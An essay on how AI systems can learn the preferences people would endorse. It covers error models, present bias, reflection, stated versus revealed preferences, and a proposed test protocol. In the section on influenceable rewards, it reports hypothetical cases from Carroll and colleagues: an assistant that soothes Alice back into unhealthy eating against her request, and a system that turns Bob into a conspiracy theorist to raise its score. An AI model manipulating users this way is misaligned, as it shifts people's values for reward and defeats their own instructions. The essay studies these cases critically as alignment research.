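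Recovering a ranking doesn't establish what it represents. Masatlioglu and Vu use rational choice both to describe deliberate thinking and as a benchmark for good decisions. They note that the same formula also fits someone who follows a recommended ranking with probability α and otherwise ignores it. If the viewer follows a magazine's advice about sleep one night in five, the method will correctly recover the magazine's ranking. They add that system 1 can be accurate on average, so its choices aren't necessarily mistakes.

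### When removing errors is enough

Removing the errors from a person's choices reveals the preference they endorse if they have a stable ranking of options behind their behaviour, accept the standard used to tell their errors from their wants, and would not change that ranking on reflection.

Armstrong and Mindermann write p for the planner and R for the reward. If a person has a stable ranking, there is an R to find. If they accept the standard, they agree about which parts of their behaviour belong in p. The remaining condition is that reflection would not lead them to replace R with a different reward, R′. Better modelling of error can improve p and so lead to a more accurate R, but it provides no way to get from R to R′.

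| Case | Is there a stable ranking? | Does the person accept the standard of error? | Would reflection leave the ranking unchanged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false belief about which shop is open | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Present bias | Disputed | Depends on the person | Often, if the other two hold |
| A contented meat-eater | Yes | Yes | No |

### A closed noodle shop

Suppose noodles are worth 10 to Beth and a meal at the café is worth 8. She walks to the noodle shop, finds it closed and goes to the café. An observer who allows for her false belief can infer, as before, that she prefers noodles.

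If someone tells Beth that the shop is closed, she will change her route but still prefer noodles, and she will agree that walking there was a mistake. Bernheim and Rangel would discard her choice of route for the same reason. The doubts of Infante and colleagues matter little here, because correcting the mistake requires only her ranking of two meals. A machine that finds her another noodle shop pursues a goal she would endorse.

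The result is clear because her false belief, about the opening time, concerns only how to get what she wants. If she learned instead that the noodle shop cheats its staff, she might stop wanting to eat there. A designer therefore can't assume that correcting a person's false beliefs will leave their ranking of the options unchanged.

### Present bias

It is less clear whether the viewer's late episodes are a mistake. The viewer may have one preference that temptation distorts, or may want different things at breakfast and at midnight. Bernheim and Rangel report arguments for both sides. People may judge a reward more clearly from a distance, when it doesn't tempt them, or they may appreciate it properly only when it is immediate and concrete.

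One approach is to count only decisions in which a person fixes a whole plan at once, and discard plans that emerge from a series of decisions. Bernheim and Rangel apply this to spending a fixed sum over time. The best plan is then the one the person would choose on the first day, *including* the extra weight they give to that day. If the periods are days, this plan hardly differs from the one they would choose without the extra weight. Even so, the approach gives the person's first-day preferences priority over their later ones, which they might not accept on the second day.

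It can help for a designer to ask whether the person accepts the standard by which a choice counts as a mistake. Suppose one viewer buys a timer that turns off the television and is grateful the next morning. Another says that late episodes are the best part of the day and worth being tired for. Treating the late episodes as errors probably brings the target closer to what the first viewer would endorse, but it replaces the second viewer's judgement with the designer's.

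Asking people which preferences they endorse doesn't solve the problem, because they usually reflect at a calm moment, when they can't watch the episode. The definition of an endorsed preference may therefore favour what the viewer wants in the morning from the start. To be properly informed, the viewer would have to remember accurately both how good the episode felt and how tired they were afterwards.

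### A contented meat-eater

Suppose a woman happily eats meat every day. She knows which shops are open, plans her meals well and orders the same food a week in advance as she does when hungry. She has no wish to lose her taste for meat and already knows the main facts about how farms treat animals. But if she spent some weeks thinking about those facts, she would give up meat.

Suppose she scores a meal as

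taste − w × harm to animals

where w is how much the harm matters to her. A meat dish has a taste of 5 and a harm of 4, while a vegetable dish has a taste of 3 and a harm of zero. At present her w is 0.2, so meat scores 4.2 and vegetables 3. After reflection her w would be 0.8, and meat would score 1.8. The ranking reverses once w passes 0.5, and she now plans perfectly well with a w of 0.2.

No correction for error will reveal the 0.8. Her choices never conflict, so P\* ranks meat above vegetables. Her second-order desires support her eating habits, and her impulsive and reflective systems both favor meat. A machine that learned her reward function exactly would keep buying meat.

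The standard for judging mistakes could take more account of reflection. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* recommends *resource rationality*, which explains apparent errors as a sensible use of limited time and computation. Observers who adopt it give more weight to decisions people make after longer deliberation, and associate preferences with how people would act if they were more thoughtful and informed. This is a reasonable way to interpret rushed decisions, but the woman could spend an hour comparing steaks without considering whether to eat meat at all. Even her most careful choices in the shop may contain no evidence of what she would decide if she did.

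A strong objection to acting on the prediction without asking her is that the ranking with w at 0.8 isn't hers yet, so a machine that stopped buying meat would be imposing a view she has never held. But this doesn't make her present ranking the one she would endorse on reflection. What she would endorse might also depend on which arguments she heard and who presented them, in which case there is no single answer. A better model of error could help with the closed shop and the late episodes. Here the model is already correct, and the open question is how much weight to give a judgement she hasn't made.

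### Norms for an assistant

If reflection can change what people want, perhaps no preference makes a good target, as Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They object that rational choice theory explains how to satisfy preferences but not which preferences are acceptable, for example about how to value animal lives. They consider aiming at better-informed preferences a partial solution. It works when people change their minds by learning or reasoning, but preferences can also drift or adapt to addictive or oppressive surroundings without becoming better informed.

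One proposal is that an AI system should follow norms that suit its role. A system with a narrow task should meet the standards for doing that task well, and a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant. Such an assistant would admit uncertainty about what the user wants and help with hard choices without pretending to know the best answer. It would respect the user's values, which can take priority over immediate requests, and let those values develop without manipulating them. It would also consider other people, and might refuse to help the user harm them.

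The paper argues that some training methods already work partly this way. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare a system's outputs, and the system learns to produce the kind they rate more highly. The raters typically judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than saying what they want for themselves, although developers usually describe the method as learning preferences.

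A good assistant of this kind could buy the woman her meat, answer honestly if she asked about farming, and leave her to decide what to do. That seems better than ignoring her capacity to reflect or acting on a forecast of what she would conclude. It works because the assistant can behave well without first identifying her endorsed preference.

The obvious objection is that people will now disagree about the norms instead. A vegetarian may think that a good assistant should raise the subject of farming without being asked, and a farmer may call that manipulation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ask whose judgements should determine the standards, and answer that the people affected should negotiate and agree on them. In one of their examples, most users would enjoy stories that copy protected work, but copyright holders could have a veto. In another, the people most exposed to a harm would have more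 say in judging it. Both proposals are plausible, but people can disagree about who should get a veto or more say as much as about the original preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also concede that it isn't obvious how to separate legitimate changes in a person's values from illegitimate ones, which an assistant must do to avoid manipulation.

Moving the dispute still helps because people can openly debate a published norm, whereas a designer's assumption about the viewer's temptation may be hidden in a choice model. Two people who disagree about what the viewer really wants might agree that the assistant should ask at breakfast, remind the viewer of the answer at midnight, and play the episode if they still insist. But this rule isn't neutral, because it lets the midnight choice override the breakfast one. The assistant also still has to learn what each user wants, as the paper acknowledges,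 so it needs some account of the viewer's errors even after everyone agrees on how it should behave.

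## Testing the learned reward against what people endorse

Once a system has learned a reward function, a tester can compare it with the person's later choices, with what the person says, or with what the person concludes after informed reflection. A reward function can pass one of these comparisons and fail another, so the tester has to choose which comparison to use before looking at the results.

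Data from the viewer's next 30 nights can't distinguish the plain Boltzmann model, which infers that watching is better, from the model with a temptation of 1.2, which infers that sleep is better. Thirty more morning decisions would favour the temptation model. If the temptation is absent in the morning, that model predicts about 11 episodes and the plain model predicts 20, while the actual count is 6. But this shows only that the temptation model better predicts the viewer's morning choices. If those choices are the biased ones, matching them moves the learned reward further from what the viewer would endorse.

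Both of these tests use choices, so they test revealed preference. A simulation has a true reward because a programmer wrote it, and onlookers can say what they infer about someone. But only the viewer's own considered judgement can test endorsement, and neither of these sources provides it.

### Statements as noisy choices

Many systems already take in what people say, but as more data to learn from. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat almost anything a person does around a robot as a choice that is approximately rational for the reward the person has in mind. The modeller specifies the set C of options the person chose from, and a *grounding* ψ, which translates each option into things the robot might do. Boltzmann rationality then gives

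P(c | r, C) = exp(β E[r(ψ(c))]) / Σ exp(β E[r(ψ(c′))]), summing over every option c′ in C

When someone compares two routes, they choose between the routes themselves. When someone switches the robot off, they choose to make it stay where it is rather than let it carry on. A physical correction is a choice among all the pushes the person could have given. An instruction such as "avoid the rug" is a choice among sentences, and the robot interprets it as referring to all the routes that miss the rug. Considering what else the person could have said can help the robot understand an instruction. For example, the robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by standing still, but a person who wanted that would probably have said so.

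Jeon and colleagues combine several signals by multiplying their probabilities, giving each signal its own β. Their method treats a person's testimony as evidence in the same way as a push or a button press, and the testimony's β determines how much it counts.

Suppose the system again compares two hypotheses, that watching is better by 0.69 and that sleep is better by 0.69. After thirty nights, the odds are 1,024 to one in favour of watching. One afternoon the viewer says "I'd rather sleep", when they could have said "I'd rather watch".

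| β for the statement | Effect on the odds for sleep | Odds for watching afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doubles them | 512 to 1 |
| 5 | Multiplies them by 32 | 32 to 1 |
| 10 | Multiplies them by 1,024 | Even |

At a β of 1, the statement counts for as much as one early night. At 10, it offsets the month's evidence, but another month of similar nights would outweigh it. If β is large enough, the statement acts as a constraint, because no realistic number of nights could outweigh it. The formula doesn't determine which value is right.

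This is a sensible way to handle slips of the tongue, and it lets a robot learn from evidence that earlier methods did not use. But it assumes that a single reward produces everything the person says and does, with random noise added to each. If the viewer's nightly choices and statements disagree because one of them is systematically biased, the formula gives a weighted compromise between them. A designer could shift the estimate towards sleep by adding a temptation term for the nightly choices alone, but this would assume that the statements are unbiased. Jeon and colleagues warn that with the wrong model of the person, a robot may infer a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand.

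A tester also needs to know which statements the system learned from. If the learned reward agrees with those statements, that may show only that somebody gave them a high β.

### Thirteen lotteries or a written instruction

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested whether people convey their preferences to an AI agent better through choices or through words. Their 267 subjects each chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote an instruction telling an agent how to choose for them. The researchers gave each subject's choices to one copy of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, and the instruction to another. Both copies predicted what the subject would choose in 13 new pairs. The subjects had a reason to take care because an agent's decision could determine their bonus.

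| What the predictor had | Later choices matched |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the subject | 65% |
| The subject's written instruction | 71% |
| An instruction that Claude wrote from the subject's choices | 73% |
| The subject's 13 choices | 74% |
| An expected-utility model fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

The three-point advantage of choices over instructions is small but statistically significant (p < 0.001). Choices on two well-chosen lottery pairs matched a written instruction. Choices worked better for 46% of subjects, instructions worked better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Subjects could also pick which agent would act for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than guessing.

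The advantage of choices over instructions was larger for subjects whose choices showed more *Allais-type* patterns, named after the economist Maurice Allais. Someone shows the Allais pattern if they prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair divides every chance in the first by four, so under expected utility theory the preference should stay the same. Ellis and Huang gave each subject four opportunities to show this pattern or a related one. Subjects who showed none were about equally predictable from choices and from instructions. With each additional pattern, the match rate fell by 4.1 points for instructions but only 2.6 points for choices, so the advantage of choices was about six points larger among subjects who showed all four than among those who showed none.

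Ellis and Huang conclude that people have trouble putting their preferences into words, especially complicated ones. That may well be right, but the experiment treated subjects' later choices as their true preferences, so it counted any mismatch as a fault in the written instructions. Suppose a subject writes "take the higher average payment" and later picks a safer lottery with a lower average. The experiment would count this against the instruction whether the subject forgot to mention that they like safety or wrote down the rule they would stand by and then failed to follow it.

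The results with instructions that Claude wrote don't show which of these explanations is right. Those instructions nearly closed the gap, and Ellis and Huang take this as a sign that informative instructions exist and that people struggle to write them. But Claude wrote them from the subject's choices, so they would predict similar choices well even if the subject would reject some of those choices on reflection.

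This hardly matters for the question of how much to predict, and the result is useful to anyone who wants an agent to choose as its user would. The researchers could have tested endorsement by asking subjects which answer they wanted to keep on the questions where the two agents disagreed, about three per subject. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when what they say differs from what they choose, for example because of present bias.

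They also gave some agents both the choices and the instruction. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instruction 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. A developer who chooses a language model therefore also chooses how much weight testimony gets, much as a designer does when setting β for a statement.

### Urgent emails

People can also be wrong about why they choose as they do. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) gave 50 people who handle email at work descriptions of 16 emails that varied in urgency, the effort needed to write them, the importance of the sender, and whether they were routine. Each person saw 15 pairs and chose which email in each pair they would rather have an AI system help draft, giving 750 comparisons.

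When people were asked afterwards to rank the four features by importance, they put urgency first, with an average rank of 2.06. But urgency had no overall correlation with their choices, while effort, with an average rank of 2.18, had a correlation of 0.60. A rule that weighted the features as people said they did predicted 57.7% of choices, compared with 58.9% for equal weights and 61.3% for weights based on behaviour. The behavioural weights correctly predicted about 27 more of the 750 comparisons than the stated weights did.

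Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion of preferences, which seems too strong when the average ranks for urgency and effort are so close. Urgency may also have opposite effects on different emails that cancel out on average. People tended to want help with routine urgent emails but not unusual ones, although this interaction wasn't statistically significant.

The result of testing a reward function can depend on what people are asked. These participants were bad at explaining what drove their choices, but someone can misjudge that and still know which of two drafts they would rather have had help with. A person who ranks urgency first might also be describing how they think an assistant *should* set priorities, which their past choices can't disprove.

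### Feeds that young adults would build

Social media offers a more familiar example of people choosing differently from what they say they want. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, gave American users aged 18 to 24 one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. The participants then divided ten coins among eight similar posts to show what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from high-quality sources, but didn't engage with those sources more when scrolling.

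The final sample was 20 people. The researchers counted a gap when someone engaged with low-quality news but then gave that category at most one coin. They excluded four people who showed no gap, because they wanted to learn how people with a gap understand it. The study therefore can't show how common the gap is.

In hour-long interviews, the 20 participants arranged up to 15 posts into a feed for one of three invented people, explaining their decisions as they went. They then saw their feed beside one that ranked the same posts by the engagement they had received on Facebook. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement feed less than randomly ordered feeds did (p = 0.01), and participants described their own feeds as more satisfying.

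This comes closer to a considered judgement than a choice or a quick survey answer does, since participants had time, gave reasons and saw an alternative. But they were judging what an invented activist or young conservative should see. The researchers used invented people to make participants less likely to give answers that would make them look good. The drawback is that someone may think a feed of fact-checks is right for a stranger but not want it after their own working day.

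### Asking people about their motives

A system could instead infer a motive and ask the person whether it is right. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded participants' computer screens for at least four days. A language model described what each person did, grouped the descriptions, and proposed motives that would explain them. It then grouped the motives from different days to find the ones that recurred. If a student has a chatbot do their homework, such a system might infer that the student wants to learn but has taken on too much, and set aside study time in their calendar.

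Nine participants rated 174 statements about themselves on a scale from −3 to 3. Inferred motives scored much higher than a rival system's factual observations for revealing something important about them (1.17 against −0.37). The motives scored slightly lower for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72), though this difference could be chance (p = 0.08). Twelve other people rated 140 actions that an AI agent proposed to take for them. Actions based on inferred motives scored 4.60 out of 7 for meeting underlying needs, against 3.84 for actions based only on the task. The raters found both kinds equally useful in the moment.

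This test used the participants' own opinions as its measure, which suits the question better than their later behaviour would. But a person may find a description of their motives convincing even if it is false, and these participants rated the statements without first weighing evidence for and against them.

One participant's reaction shows why the question should be split in two. The system had inferred a harmful tension between his research and cooking with friends. He wondered, "Is my life in disarray because I cook too much?" He then agreed that the two competed for his time but disagreed that this was bad. A single accuracy rating would have combined these answers, though only the second bears on what he endorses.

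### When the system changes the answer

All these studies measure people who have had little time to be changed by the system under test. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers what happens once the system has changed them. In one example, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries makes her more satisfied than encouraging her to eat well, so it soothes her, and she goes back to unhealthy food. She ends up content and approves of what the assistant did, so it would pass a test that asked her only at the end.

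Carroll and colleagues formalise this by letting the person's reward parameter θ change over time. The machine's action affects the next θ as well as the next state of the world:

P(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

The same action can now get a different score from each θ. In another example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want them. Bob scores the first exposure at −100 by his original preferences, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further exposure at +100. A system that adds up Bob's reward at each moment gains from three or more exposures, and one that maximises his final evaluation gains from the first.

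Using only the person's original preferences is also a problem, because it can lock in a view they would have outgrown. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, a system built this way keeps him one even if he later has doubts.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. They group correcting for cognitive biases, for which they cite Evans and colleagues, with objectives that give one reward function special authority. Even if that function is the right one, a machine that maximises it may still change the person into someone who disagrees with that function. The most cautious objective allows a policy only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have, and in Bob's case only doing nothing meets that condition.

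In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not always bad, so designers should govern it. One of their conditions is that a person should not be too dissatisfied with how things went, judging by the preferences they have at the end. Alice's assistant meets this condition, so the condition can work only alongside limits on manipulation, which they also propose.

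They add that asking about a preference can change it. People judge a medical treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the numbers are equivalent. They may also rank options differently when they price them than when they choose between them. A tester's questions therefore have a small influence on the preferences being tested.

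Choices are no more reliable as a standard for testing the reward. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that researchers should measure behaviour, preferences and values separately, partly because recommendations change the behaviour that the next version of the recommender learns from. She cites the MusicLab experiment, which ranked unknown songs by how often earlier visitors had downloaded them. A few songs became very popular, but which ones varied between identical copies of the site, and a song's quality poorly predicted its success.

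A comparison group can reveal this kind of influence by an assistant that starts late episodes. Suppose that 70 out of 100 viewers endorse sleep before they get the assistant, and 40 do after three months with it. In a similar group without it, the number falls from 70 to 65, so the assistant has changed the minds of about 25 viewers. Judged only by the final answers, its policy of starting episodes now suits 60 viewers instead of 30, although the policy hasn't changed. The viewers' later approval therefore isn't independent evidence for the assistant. The influence may still not have been bad, since the viewers may have learned that late nights do them less harm than they feared.

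### A test protocol

To test whether the temptation term brought the learned reward closer to what people endorse, the tester should fit the plain model and the temptation model, then freeze both before asking anyone for a considered judgement. Otherwise the designer could adjust the temptation term until it matched the answers. The tester should also include viewers whose choices match their stated judgements, because a model that "corrects" people who have made no mistake does harm.

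| When | What to elicit | What the viewer has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| For a month before the assistant arrives | Night and morning choices, enjoyment that night, tiredness the next day | Whatever they would normally know |
| At the end of that month | A considered ranking of whole evenings, each including the day after | Their own record, the evidence on sleep, and the best case for each option |
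| Two weeks later | The same ranking, and which to keep where it conflicts with their choices | The same material in a different order |
| After three months, with and without the assistant | The same ranking again | The same material, updated |

The questions should be about outcomes, because people explain their motives poorly, and about the viewer's own life, because people may want different things for a stranger. The tester should separate facts from judgements by asking first whether late episodes make the viewer tired, then whether they are worth the tiredness. Nobody should tell the viewer what either model inferred. Half the viewers should reflect at night and half in the morning, so that the test doesn't favour the morning's preferences. If a viewer's answer changes with the order of the material, the tester should record that the viewer has no settled ranking.

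Suppose 200 viewers give settled answers, and the models use only each viewer's choices over 30 nights. Under the plain model, watching counts as better for anyone who watches on more than 15 nights. Under the other model, with a temptation of 1.2, it counts as better only for those who watch on 24 or more. The last two columns give two possible results.

| Nights watched out of 30 | Viewers | Plain model | Temptation model | Endorse sleep, result A | Endorse sleep, result B |
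|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 15 | 30 | Sleep | Sleep | 27 | 27 |
| 16 to 23 | 80 | Watching | Sleep | 52 | 52 |
| 24 or more | 90 | Watching | Watching | 30 | 60 |

The models make different predictions only for the 80 viewers in the middle row. The temptation model is right for 52 of them and the plain model for 28. If the two models were equally likely to be right, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in a hundred. Under result A, the temptation model matches the considered judgements of 139 of all 200 viewers, and the plain model matches those of 115.

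The tester should also compare both models with a simple rule that sleep is better for everyone. Under result A the rule matches only 109, so the temptation model has used the viewers' choices to tell apart people who endorse different things. Under result B the temptation model still beats the plain one, by 109 to 85, but the rule matches 139. In that case, the temptation term has moved the target closer to what people endorse only by favouring sleep, and ignoring the choices would have moved it closer still.

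To count as evidence of endorsement, the temptation model's advantage should appear both among viewers who reflected at night and among those who reflected in the morning, and it should last for the two weeks. If it appears only in the morning group, the learned reward has only moved closer to what people want in the morning. If it appears only after three months with the assistant, the assistant's influence on viewers is the more likely explanation. If the temptation model predicts viewers' later choices better but doesn't match more of their considered judgements, its learned reward is no closer to what they endorse.

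A designer might respond to result B by raising the model's temptation value until the model also output "sleep" for the heaviest watchers. That could be a good correction, but the tester would need new viewers to check it. The new value would also have come from what people said after reflection, not from how they spent their nights.
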